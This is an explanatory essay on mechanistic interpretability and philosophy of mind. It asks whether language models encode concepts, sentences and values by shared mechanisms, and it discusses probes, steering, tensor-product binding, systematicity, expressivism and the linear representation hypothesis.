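# Do language models encode concepts, sentences and values by the same mechanism?

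## What are the three kinds of meaning, and what would make their mechanism the same?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Engineers specify how the model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find out after training how it represents the meaning of words and sentences. The field that attempts this, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal states and computations as well as its output.

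The word "lie" stands for a concept, the sentence "Ann lied to Pete" makes a claim, and "lying is bad" expresses a value that most people hold. A language model has to handle all three kinds of meaning, and whether it uses one mechanism or several is an open question. The question is hard partly because "the same mechanism" can mean several things, and an experiment that settles the question in one sense may not settle it in the others.

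### Concepts, propositions and values

A *concept* is what a word or phrase stands for, apart from any claim someone makes with it. The concept of lying appears in "Ann lied to Pete", in the question "Did Ann lie?" and in a dictionary entry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and allows that some of a network's concepts may have no human name. Identifying a concept can require context. For example, "lie" also means to rest flat, and only the surrounding words show which concept is present.

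A *proposition* is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Pete lied to Ann" uses the same words and concepts as "Ann lied to Pete", but either sentence could be true without the other. A model that held only an unordered list of the concepts could not tell the two apart. It must also track who lied to whom, which researchers call role binding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that general talk of a network's "features" obscures the difference between representing an object, property or relation and representing an entire fact. The paper treats whether and how models build representations of facts from representations of their parts as an open question.

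Even the single concept in this example, lying, needs a careful definition. Williams and colleagues set out the usual philosophical one, that a liar makes a false assertion to someone without believing it. Deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, which a footballer can do without words by feinting. Jokes, novels and honest mistakes contain falsehoods that are not lies. An experimenter who finds an internal signal that responds to every false sentence has therefore not yet found the concept of lying.

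The word "value" covers at least three things, one of which is a topic. A model that has learned from novels, sermons and statute books that discuss honesty will represent it much as it represents bridges or tax law. This representation is a *value concept*. A model with this concept can recognise Ann's behaviour as dishonest. It can also write that her lie was wrong, because that is what people usually write about lies.

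Unlike a value concept, an *evaluative representation* tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, regardless of its other properties. Suppose the model is playing a game in which bluffing scores points. A bluff is still dishonest, so the value concept applies to it, but it may be the best move available, and an evaluative representation would then mark it as good. The same representation could mark a lie, a lost game and a failed calculation as bad, even though they have little in common as topics.

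The third kind of meaning is a preference that drives choice. A model disposed not to lie, for example, tends to answer Pete truthfully even when the truth is awkward. A model could define honesty correctly and rate Ann's lie as bad, yet still give Pete a false answer. The closest parallel in the philosophy of representation is the distinction between a proposition and the attitude a system takes to it. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, though the proposition is the same. They also warn that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions. In experiments, "preference" can therefore mean a state that makes the model choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything about it.

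### How a transformer handles the sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here they might be "Ann", "lied", "to" and "Pete". It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

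h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is the stream as the layer receives it and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Because each layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that the components have written so far. That makes it possible to ask which component contributed what.

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position (a "value" here is a vector to pass on). The head takes the dot product of the query at position t with the key at each position t′, divides it by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted mixture of values to position t. If a head's query at "lied" matches its key at "Ann",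 the head can bring information about the subject to "lied". In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "lied" has no access to "Pete". The model can therefore represent the whole proposition only at "Pete" or later, which affects where researchers should look for it.

The feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each position separately. They project the vector into a much wider space, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back. According to Barez and colleagues, they often transform features and retrieve stored facts. In the example, a feed-forward layer at "lied" could add the information that the act is dishonest, which no single token contains.

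After the last layer the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y))

in which x is the text so far, y is a candidate next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "Ann lied to Pete, so he no longer trusts", a good model gives "her" a high probability.

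Training adjusts the network's weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. A network that has had only this training is a *base model*. *Post-training* then shapes its behaviour, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. The base model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about liars, but people usually don't reward or correct the model for the honesty of its own answers until post-training.

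### Four senses of sameness

Two contents could share a *vehicle*, the part or pattern of the network that carries them. Vehicles are easily confused with contents. Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a direction in a network's activations and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Not every physical property belongs to the vehicle. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, give the example of a paper map, where the printed shapes and colours carry the content but the type of paper does not, because the reader is sensitive only to the shapes and colours. In a transformer, the candidates include activation vectors, attention patterns and weights. The philosopher Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, urges a distinction between contents stored in a network's weights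 and contents of the activations that pass through it. The running example includes both kinds. What lying is must be stored in the weights, since the model brings it to every text. That Ann lied to Pete can only be in the activations, because the model has just read it.

The *format* is how a content is laid out in its vehicle, for example as a direction, a curve or a set of role slots. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo distinguish formats by the computations that a vehicle can undergo, and they illustrate what a format explains with the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's discussion of baboons. Female baboons track a two-tier hierarchy, which ranks families and the members within each family. If their brains stored it as a list of sentence-like items ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z"), one change of rank would require many separate updates. A format like a family tree could hold the same facts, but moving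 one animal would change all its relations at once.

A shared *operation* means that the same computation reads and uses both contents. Mallory links this closely to format. Distances between activation vectors can represent something in a transformer because attention heads use those distances when they compute dot products between vectors. An older recurrent network compresses the text into one hidden state and has no operation that compares its embeddings, so the relations between them represent nothing. Still, two contents can share a format without sharing an operation. For example, one direction that marks dishonesty might feed both a component that picks the word "liar" and a quite different component that determines whether the model itself answers truthfully.

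The *training signal* is what the model was rewarded or corrected for when the representation formed. One cannot identify it by inspecting the finished network. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps, but Barez and colleagues report that a feature's direction can rotate during post-training, and that the dictionary-learning methods now used for such comparisons cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

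Two representations in the same model can share a mechanism in some senses but not in others. Lee and colleagues collect results on GPT-2 small, a small language model, including evidence that it represents the sentiment of film reviews along a direction and the days of the week on a circle. Both representations are in activation vectors and arose from next-token prediction, so they have the same kind of vehicle and the same training signal, but different formats.

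The example also shows that any two kinds of meaning share a mechanism if it is described coarsely enough. At that level, everything in a transformer has the same vehicle, because everything passes through the residual stream, and everything in a base model has the same training signal. Claims of a common mechanism become informative when they are about something more specific, such as a direction, a group of attention heads or a particular kind of feedback. Mallory expects several vehicles and several formats even within one network.

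### Probes and interventions

Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that the network forms a representation, meaning that it turns its input into activations from which one can recover some property. The second is that the network uses this representation to compute its output. Probes test the first claim, but testing the second requires an intervention.

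A *linear probe* is a weighted sum, fitted on activations, that predicts a property of the input. To look for honesty, a researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each sentence as honest or dishonest, and fits weights W and a constant b so that Wh + b predicts the label from the activation vector h. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain easily readable information that predicts the label, but it may not be the information the researcher had in mind. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations encode which word is present, and a dishonesty probe could similarly be detecting the word "lied". As a precaution, the researcher can run a control task, which involves fitting the probe again on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones.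 If the difference is small, the probe's success is only weak evidence about the representation.

Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because it can depend on how researchers define the property they probe for. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in work that Lee and colleagues review, probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes of the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer.

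A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recommended interventions for this reason, and Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes cases where probes recovered the correct answer from the internal states of models that output a hallucination, so the decoded information did not determine the output.

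*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. A common method subtracts the average activation on dishonest examples from the average on honest ones to get a vector v, then replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the answers become more honest, the direction influences behaviour. But the added vector can disturb several features at once, so it may influence behaviour in an unintended way. A direction that works on one task or model may also fail on another.

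*Ablation* removes a direction or a component to see what depended on it. For a direction w the formula is

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves the vector with no component along w. A drop in performance is evidence that the model relied on what the researcher took out, provided that the removal did not damage neighbouring information. If nothing changes, the model may never have used the direction, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues stress that redundancy of this kind is common.

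*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can save an activation while the model processes "Ann lied to Pete. The liar was", insert it at the same place while the model processes "Pete lied to Ann. The liar was", and measure how far the answer moves from "Pete" towards "Ann". Dividing that shift by the full difference between the two unpatched runs gives a score near 1 if the patch carries over the whole effect and near 0 if it carries over none. A patch at the first token only swaps one name for another, which produces something like "Ann lied to Ann", and a patch at the last token may only carry over the finished answer. Evidence about role binding therefore has to come from somewhere in between. Even careful work of this sort tends to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that the circuits researchers identify typically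 explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

Steering and ablation show that some later component uses a direction, but not which operation uses it. To identify that operation, researchers have to trace the path from one component to the next.

### Why failed transfer does not prove separate codes

To find out whether two contents share a direction, researchers often train a probe on one and test it on the other. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out the simplest case using coloured shapes. A probe learns to tell red squares from red circles and is then tested on blue ones. If it follows the difference between the average red square and the average red circle, it transfers only to the extent that this difference points the same way as the corresponding difference for blue. It works fully if the two directions align perfectly, fails if they are at right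 angles, and swaps the labels of the blue shapes if they are opposite.

Most probes, however, do not point along the difference between averages. Imagine that one number in the activation vector carries honesty plus some noise, and that another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights point partly along a number that has nothing to do with honesty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference between averages a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes across 25 tasks and two models. The median cosine between the probes' weights and the pattern was only 0.30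 in one model and 0.23 in the other (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), while the pattern matched the difference between averages almost perfectly, at 0.99. Two datasets with different noise can therefore yield dissimilar probes for the same underlying direction.

A better measure of similarity partly solves this problem. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two probes can differ along the others and still classify almost identically. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This weighted cosine predicted transfer between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

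Interventions can also reveal a shared code that a probe's accuracy does not show. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to tell left from right in a model that handles both images and text. The probe was only 60 per cent accurate at telling above from below, little better than guessing. Yet amplifying the probe's direction inside the model corrected a third of the model's mistakes about above and below, far more than amplifying random directions did. The researchers infer that the two axes share a component that encodes which object comes first and which second.

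Successful transfer between datasets also doesn't show that probes have learned the same direction. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes for rhetorical questions transferred in part from one dataset to another, though the directions they had learned were only weakly aligned, with cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4. A probe's accuracy doesn't establish whether a representation is linear, either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property from a wide enough layer of random features, and that it can fail on a truly linear representation when many features overlap in the same space. Testing whether honesty as a topic and honesty as a preference share a code therefore requires an intervention as well as a pair of probes.

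## Why might sentences and values need more than concepts do?

A model could have an excellent vector for every word and still lose what a sentence says. Imagine a space with only two dimensions, in which dog = (2, 1), bites = (0, 1) and man = (1, 3). The simplest way to combine the words is to add their vectors:

dog + bites + man = (2, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 5)

man + bites + dog = (1, 3) + (0, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 5)

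If a sentence were encoded as the sum of its word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same encoding. Extra dimensions or better word vectors would not help, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The sum would be enough to file a news story under the right topic, but not to tell who bit whom.

A transformer receives word order as well as the words, so it is not limited to this sum. But representing the three concepts well is not enough to work out who did what. Some part of the network also has to use the word order.

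### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known argument that thinking requires more than a stock of concepts in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against connectionism, the theory that a network of simple units with weighted connections describes thought itself, not only the brain tissue underneath it. They observed that a traveller with a phrase book can memorise how to say one thing without knowing how to say another, but a native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. The same is true of thought, since anyone who can think the first can also think the second. This property is called *systematicity*.

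Their explanation is that sentences have parts. A speaker who knows the pattern "noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase", and knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, can understand four sentences, including "John loves John". If each sentence were a single unstructured item, understanding one would not help with another, just as understanding "rabbit" does not help with "tree". By the same reasoning, the thought that John loves the girl must share its parts with the thought that the girl loves John. A system of mental representations that works in this way is a *language of thought*. The argument from systematicity does not assume that people have an unlimited capacity, unlike an older argument for the same conclusion, which relied on the unlimited number of sentences that people can in principle understand. Connectionists could reply to the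 older argument that no real person has such a capacity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that someone can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer", so people can learn words separately, as if from a phrase book. Their argument therefore separates propositions from concepts. A mind could acquire and store concepts one at a time, but the ability to represent one proposition comes with the ability to represent others.

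"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" counts something as a part of a representation only if the representation contains it, as the written expression "A and B" contains "A". Suppose a network has one unit for "A and B" and another for "A", with a connection through which the first switches on the second. The network draws the right inference, but the first unit does not contain the second. Spreading a concept over many units or splitting it into features does not create parts in this sense either. Having a handle may belong to the definition of a cup, but it is not a part of the concept in the way that the word "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary".

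Building roles into the features turns "John loves Mary" into the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This distinguishes it from "Mary loves John", but it fails when someone believes two things at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both give the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but a language would then need roughly as many primitive features as it has sentences.

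None of this shows that a network cannot think in sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a language of thought, much as transistors implement a computer program. But then the language of thought would explain systematicity, and the network would only be its hardware. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux* (2009), presents this as a dilemma for connectionists, who either fail to explain systematicity or fail to offer an alternative to the language of thought.

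It is also debatable how systematic people are. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, observe that the words that fill the pattern matter, since "Tyler loves pancakes" is an ordinary sentence and "Pancakes love Tyler" is not. This is weak evidence against systematicity, because a reader has to understand the second sentence to find it odd. But it does suggest that people combine structure with expectations about the world when they process language.

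### Binding words to roles

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, showed how a network could represent structure using only vectors. It treats a structure as a set of *roles*, such as agent and patient, each with a *filler*, such as dog or man, and represents both as vectors. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product (written ⊗). It then adds these products to represent the whole structure.

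Keep dog = (2, 1) and man = (1, 3), and let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). For "dog bites man" the bindings are

dog ⊗ agent = (2×1, 2×0, 1×1, 1×0) = (2, 0, 1, 0)

man ⊗ patient = (1×0, 1×1, 3×0, 3×1) = (0, 1, 0, 3)

and their sum is (2, 1, 1, 3). For "man bites dog" the bindings are (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 2, 3, 1). The two sentences now have different vectors. (The example leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences and would need a role vector with a third dimension.)

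We can recover the agent by splitting the sentence vector into two pairs and taking the dot product of each pair with the agent vector. For "dog bites man", the pairs are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the dot products are 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and 1×1 + 3×0 = 1. These form (2, 1), the vector for dog. The same steps applied to "man bites dog", (1, 2, 3, 1), give (1, 3), the vector for man.

Retrieval is exact in this example because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they overlap, retrieving the agent also brings back part of the patient. With patient = (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "dog bites man" becomes (2.6, 0.8, 2.8, 2.4), and the agent vector now retrieves (2.6, 2.8), which is dog plus 0.6 of man. Smolensky proves that, for role vectors of equal length, the fraction mixed in is the cosine of the angle between them. He also proves that recovery can still be exact if no role vector is a weighted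 sum of the others. Recovering the agent exactly requires an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), and it retrieves (2, 1) again. A probe that recovers the agent perfectly would have to use this unbinding vector rather than the agent vector, which is another case of the difference between a filter and a pattern.

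If the only roles are agent and patient, the sum of two beliefs still doesn't record which agent goes with which verb. But roles can themselves be compounds, so that John fills the role loves ⊗ agent and Bill the role hates ⊗ agent. A language then needs vectors for its nouns, verbs and roles, but not a new primitive for every combination. However, the combined vectors need many more dimensions. If nouns and verbs had 100 dimensions each and roles had two, the full product would have 20,000. A network can use fewer dimensions by letting roles overlap and tolerating some leakage between them. For randomly chosen role vectors with 100 dimensions, Smolensky's formula implies that the total expected leakage is as large as the correct answer at about 13 bindings, though he calls this estimate very conservative because the errors partly cancel.

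However complicated the structure, the result is still a vector, and a network can store it in the same place as the vectors for single concepts. The sentence vector has a different format from the word vectors, in Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's computational sense, because extracting its agent takes an unbinding step that would make no sense for "dog" alone. So even if sentences need a richer format than concepts do, they can use the same vehicle.

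Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this solution in a 1990 reply, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that it still didn't work. One objection in the 1990 reply is that the parts of a bound vector are not present in it, so they cannot cause anything. For example, no group of numbers in (2.6, 0.8, 2.8, 2.4) is the vector for dog. This objection seems weak for a network that contains an unbinding step, because changing the agent then changes what the later layers receive. A harder objection to answer is that a designer can wire a network to represent both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", but could just as easily wire it to represent only one of them, whereas in people the two abilities always go together. Tensor products show that a network can be systematic, but they don't show that it must be. For a language model, any explanation of why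 the abilities go together would have to include its training, and only experiments on trained models can show whether they learn such bindings.

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) doubts that transformers have the right architecture for this. He argues that they support at best linear formats, whereas human language relies on richer, "supralinear" ones, and concludes that language models are models of the texts they learned from, not of human capacities. If he is right, a transformer could bind "dog" and "man" to the correct roles and still not process sentences in the format that people use.

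### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Role binding would treat "lying is wrong" exactly like "lying is common", since each has a subject and a predicate. Their connection with action seems to set values apart, and philosophers often explain this connection with the idea of *direction of fit*.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the standard example. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But suppose the man buys margarine and one of the lists has butter on it. If that is the shopping list, the man made a mistake and should go back for butter. If it is the detective's list, the detective made a mistake and should correct the list. John Searle later described the detective's list as having a word-to-world direction of fit, because the words have to match the world, and the shopping list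 as having a world-to-word direction. Beliefs resemble the detective's list, and desires resemble the shopping list.

A shopping list and a record of what was bought can contain the same words on the same kind of paper, so they must differ in how people use them. A thermostat may likewise store the current and target temperatures as the same kind of voltage, but the room determines the first while the second controls the heating. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Smith turned this difference, called direction of fit, into a test. A belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when a person sees that it is open, whereas a desire for the door to be shut tends to persist and lead the person to shut it. Direction of fit is therefore a reason to expect a model to use different operations for its descriptions and its goals, but not to encode them in different formats.

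David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the classic argument that action requires both belief and desire. Hume held that reason can discover what is true and what causes what, but that these discoveries lead people to act only if they already care about the outcome. Someone who learns that the building is on fire runs because they also want to live. Hume concluded that moral judgements must be more than beliefs about matters of fact, because they influence what people do and beliefs alone do not.

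Both premises have critics. Some philosophers think that a person could sincerely judge that lying is wrong and not care at all, in which case moral judgements could be ordinary beliefs. Such indifference is easy to imagine in a base model that has only a value concept of honesty. Other philosophers, including John McDowell and Thomas Nagel, think that some beliefs can motivate without a separate desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein investigate internal representations and dispositions to act separately when asking whether models have beliefs and desires.

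### Expressivism and the Frege–Geach problem

If moral judgements are not beliefs, perhaps moral sentences don't state facts. *Expressivism* is the theory that they express attitudes. A. J. Ayer defended an early version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that calling a theft wrong adds no fact to the statement that it happened. It only shows disapproval, as a tone of horror would. "I disapprove of lying" reports the speaker's attitude and can be false, whereas "Boo!" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. If Ayer was right, "lying is wrong" and "lying is common" have the same grammatical form but different kinds of meaning, and a mind might well handle them by different mechanisms.

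Peter Geach raised the main difficulty for expressivism in the 1960s, using Gottlob Frege's distinction between a thought and the act of asserting it. Consider this argument:

- Lying is wrong.
- If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. But someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept the second line, so the words "lying is wrong" express no disapproval there. If their meaning in the first line is the disapproval they express, they mean something different in the second. The argument would then depend on an ambiguity, like an argument that uses "bank" to mean a riverbank in one line and a lender in the next.

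Questions, negations and reports of other people's beliefs cause the same problem, and so do mixed sentences such as "If lying is wrong, Ann owes Pete an apology". The step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" works the same way whether P and Q are moral or factual. The simplest explanation is that one operation handles both, which would require moral and factual inputs to share a format. This is not a proof, because a mind could keep two formats and translate between them. But the translation would have to work for "if", "not", "or" and every other logical word, so a shared format is the simpler hypothesis.

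Simon Blackburn's *Spreading the Word* (1984) defended expressivism by appealing to attitudes towards attitudes. He suggested that the second premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has the combination they disapprove of. Critics answered that this is a moral failing, like not living up to one's own standards, rather than the logical inconsistency of accepting "P" and "if P then Q" while denying "Q".

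Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gave a more general reply. Gibbard pairs each way the world might be with each system of norms someone might accept, and identifies a sentence's meaning by the pairs it excludes. "Ann lied" excludes every pair in which Ann did not lie, whatever the norms. "Lying is wrong" excludes every pair whose norms permit lying, whatever the world is like. "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" excludes norms that forbid lying but permit getting your brother to lie. Accepting both premises leaves only norms that forbid lying and forbid getting your brother to lie, so the conclusion follows. The method also works for sentences that mix factual and normative claims.

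Negation causes a further difficulty, which Nicholas Unwin raised in 1999. "Pete thinks that lying is wrong" has three places for a "not". Pete may not think that lying is wrong, he may think that lying is not wrong, or he may think that not lying is wrong. "Pete disapproves of lying" has only two places, and neither gives the thought that lying is not wrong. Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) added the third place by giving the attitude more internal structure. To think that lying is wrong is to be for blaming people for lying, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for not blaming them. To extend this to sentences that combine moral and factual claims, Schroeder had to treat ordinary factual beliefs as ways of being for something too, and he concluded that the theory was probably false.

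Gibbard and Schroeder both started from the idea that moral judgements are a special kind of attitude, yet each arrived at a common format for moral and factual sentences. In Gibbard's system, the two kinds of sentence differ only in which half of the pair they restrict. So even if expressivism is true, there is little reason to expect a language model to compose "lying is wrong" differently from "lying is common". A difference is more likely to appear in what the model does with the sentence afterwards.

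A common format would not make values as orderly as facts. Queloz (2025) argues that normative domains are less systematic than factual ones, so language models can rely less on coherence in normative domains. ("Systematic" here means coherent, which is not its sense in the argument about John and the girl.) For example, honesty may require Ann to tell Pete something that kindness requires her to withhold, and both values may be genuine. A model could apply logic correctly to moral sentences and still be unable to infer some values from others.

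### Representations that describe and direct at once

Ruth Millikan's paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, argues that a single representation can both describe and direct. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there. The bees don't have to combine a belief about the nectar's location with a separate desire for nectar. Millikan regards such representations as more basic than beliefs and desires, which require a system that can store facts separately from goals and combine them later. Human speech can also do both, as when a parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes a custom and instructs the child to follow it.

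In Millikan's theory, whether a representation describes or directs depends on its function, which depends on its history. It describes if it can perform its function in the normal way only when it matches the world, and it directs if its function is to bring about what it represents. In animals, natural selection and learning determine that function. If training does the same in a language model, a representation of wrongness that formed during next-token prediction has the function of improving predictions, and post-training could give it the further function of shaping the model's own answers. The training signal would then partly determine what the representation means, as well as how it formed.

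Millikan's idea of pushmi-pullyu states, which both describe and direct, suits evaluative representations better than it suits sentences about values. One state could both register that a position in a game is bad and make the model avoid it. But a bee's dance can't express a conditional, and a state that always directs action can't occur in an if-clause, where it must not direct anything. A system that both reasons about values and acts on them would probably need other representations too. Most active states in a language model carry information and affect its output, so calling a state pushmi-pullyu on those grounds alone isn't informative. The label is informative only if the state influences the model's own choices, and not just its predictions about what someone else would write.

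### One space or several formats?

Mallory supports his pluralism about language models by comparing them to language. A language has words that refer to things, sentences that can be true, and separate devices for indicating force, which distinguishes an assertion from a question or an order. The comparison suggests that a network might also have several interacting systems. Mallory distinguishes three ways a network's vehicles, the things in it that carry content, could relate to what they represent. In a *nominal* format, such as some ways of numbering tokens, the arrangement of the vehicles is unrelated to the arrangement of what they represent. In an *analogue* format, the vehicles mirror some structure in the world. *Structural* representation also requires the system to compute with the relations between vehicles, as attention heads do with the distances between activation vectors.

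Mallory also points out that one can keep adding dimensions to a medium without adding any operation that is sensitive to them, so a very large space doesn't guarantee a rich format.

Nastase and colleagues argue that a single high-dimensional space accommodates all the structures of language. In their account, meaning and grammar both consist of distances, angles and directions in this space. They cite work by Hewitt and Manning that approximately recovered the syntactic trees of sentences from a model's embeddings, and later work that found particular directions encoding the type of a grammatical dependency and which word depends on the other. They deny that models process different levels of language in qualitatively different ways or implement symbolic rules. For instance, attention heads that appear to identify direct objects are also sensitive to how plausible the object is, which a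 purely grammatical rule would ignore.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Smolensky's sentence vectors are points in a single space, but they have a role structure that the word vectors lack, so representations can share a space and still be structured differently. The positions still disagree about operations, particularly whether a model has some that are specialised for structure. The evidence for a single space is also about language, from word forms to discourse, so extending the claim to what a model prefers would be a further step.

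### What experiments should find

Suppose a researcher fits an unbinding map to recover the agent from sentences about dogs and men, then tries it on sentences about senators and beavers. If the model binds fillers to roles as Smolensky proposed, the map should work about as well for the new nouns, and editing the agent's part of the vector should change the model's answer about who did the biting. If the model instead learned a separate feature for each combination, such as "dog-agent", the map should fail. The single-space view suggests that recovery would work but become less reliable as sentences become less plausible, so "man bites dog" would be harder than "dog bites man". Mallory's pluralism allows for attention heads to carry part of the binding in the relations they compute. If they do, replacing the activation vectors while holding the attention patterns fixed would shift the answer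 only part of the way.

Researchers could test moral sentences by comparing a clause on its own with the same clause after "if". An expressivist mechanism, of the kind Ayer's theory suggests, would produce a signal of disapproval for "lying is wrong" but not for "if lying is wrong, …". With a shared format, the core of the representation should be the same in both, and activations copied from one to the other should still work. Researchers would also need factual controls, such as "lying is common" and "if lying is common, …", because a model may mark the difference between asserting and supposing in every sentence. Only a larger change in the moral pair would favour the expressivist mechanism. Even then, the result would concern how the model handles moral language and wouldn't settle what people mean by it.

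If Hume is right that belief and desire are separate, researchers should be able to remove what makes a model answer honestly without damaging its knowledge that people consider lying wrong, and vice versa. If some beliefs motivate by themselves, changing the model's judgement about lying should be enough to change its answers, and the model need not have a separate motivating component. If the model has a pushmi-pullyu representation, any intervention on it that changes how bad it represents something as being should also change what the model chooses. Researchers have begun to extract vectors for models' preferences, which makes such tests possible.

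## How do language models encode concepts?

The leading hypothesis, called the *linear representation hypothesis*, is that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. If it is right, a model might have one direction for the past tense, another for French and perhaps another for lying. The further an activation extends along one of these directions, the more strongly that concept would be present. The hypothesis is about the format in which concepts are represented, but researchers often test it through the operations that read a direction.

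### From word analogies to activations

The idea became popular through word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence around it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so that

queen ≈ king + (woman − man)

Such analogies were never fully reliable. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, was 75 per cent accurate on analogy tests but less than 30 per cent accurate on a larger benchmark.

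A transformer computes a new vector for "lie" in every context, so offsets between fixed word vectors are not enough to describe how it represents words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the broader claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis's name by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later.

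The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction, so one counterexample would refute it. The weak version is that only some features are directions, which is almost impossible to refute because a defender can treat any counterexample as one of the exceptions.

### A probe, an offset and a steering vector

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make the hypothesis precise for concepts with two values, such as male and female. They define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "roi" and "reine". They separate three claims that people often make together. The first is that the vector from the first word to the second points in the same direction for every pair. The second is that a linear probe can read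 the concept from the model's activations. The third is that adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated concepts.

In the last layer, the first claim implies the second. Write λ(x) for the model's final vector after reading the text x, and γ(y) for its stored vector for the word y. Since the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

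log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The offset between the two words is also a probe, because its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". If all the pairs share an offset direction, the same probe works for all of them. An ordinary fitted probe could pick up unrelated correlations, for example if French text were mostly about men, but the offset would not.

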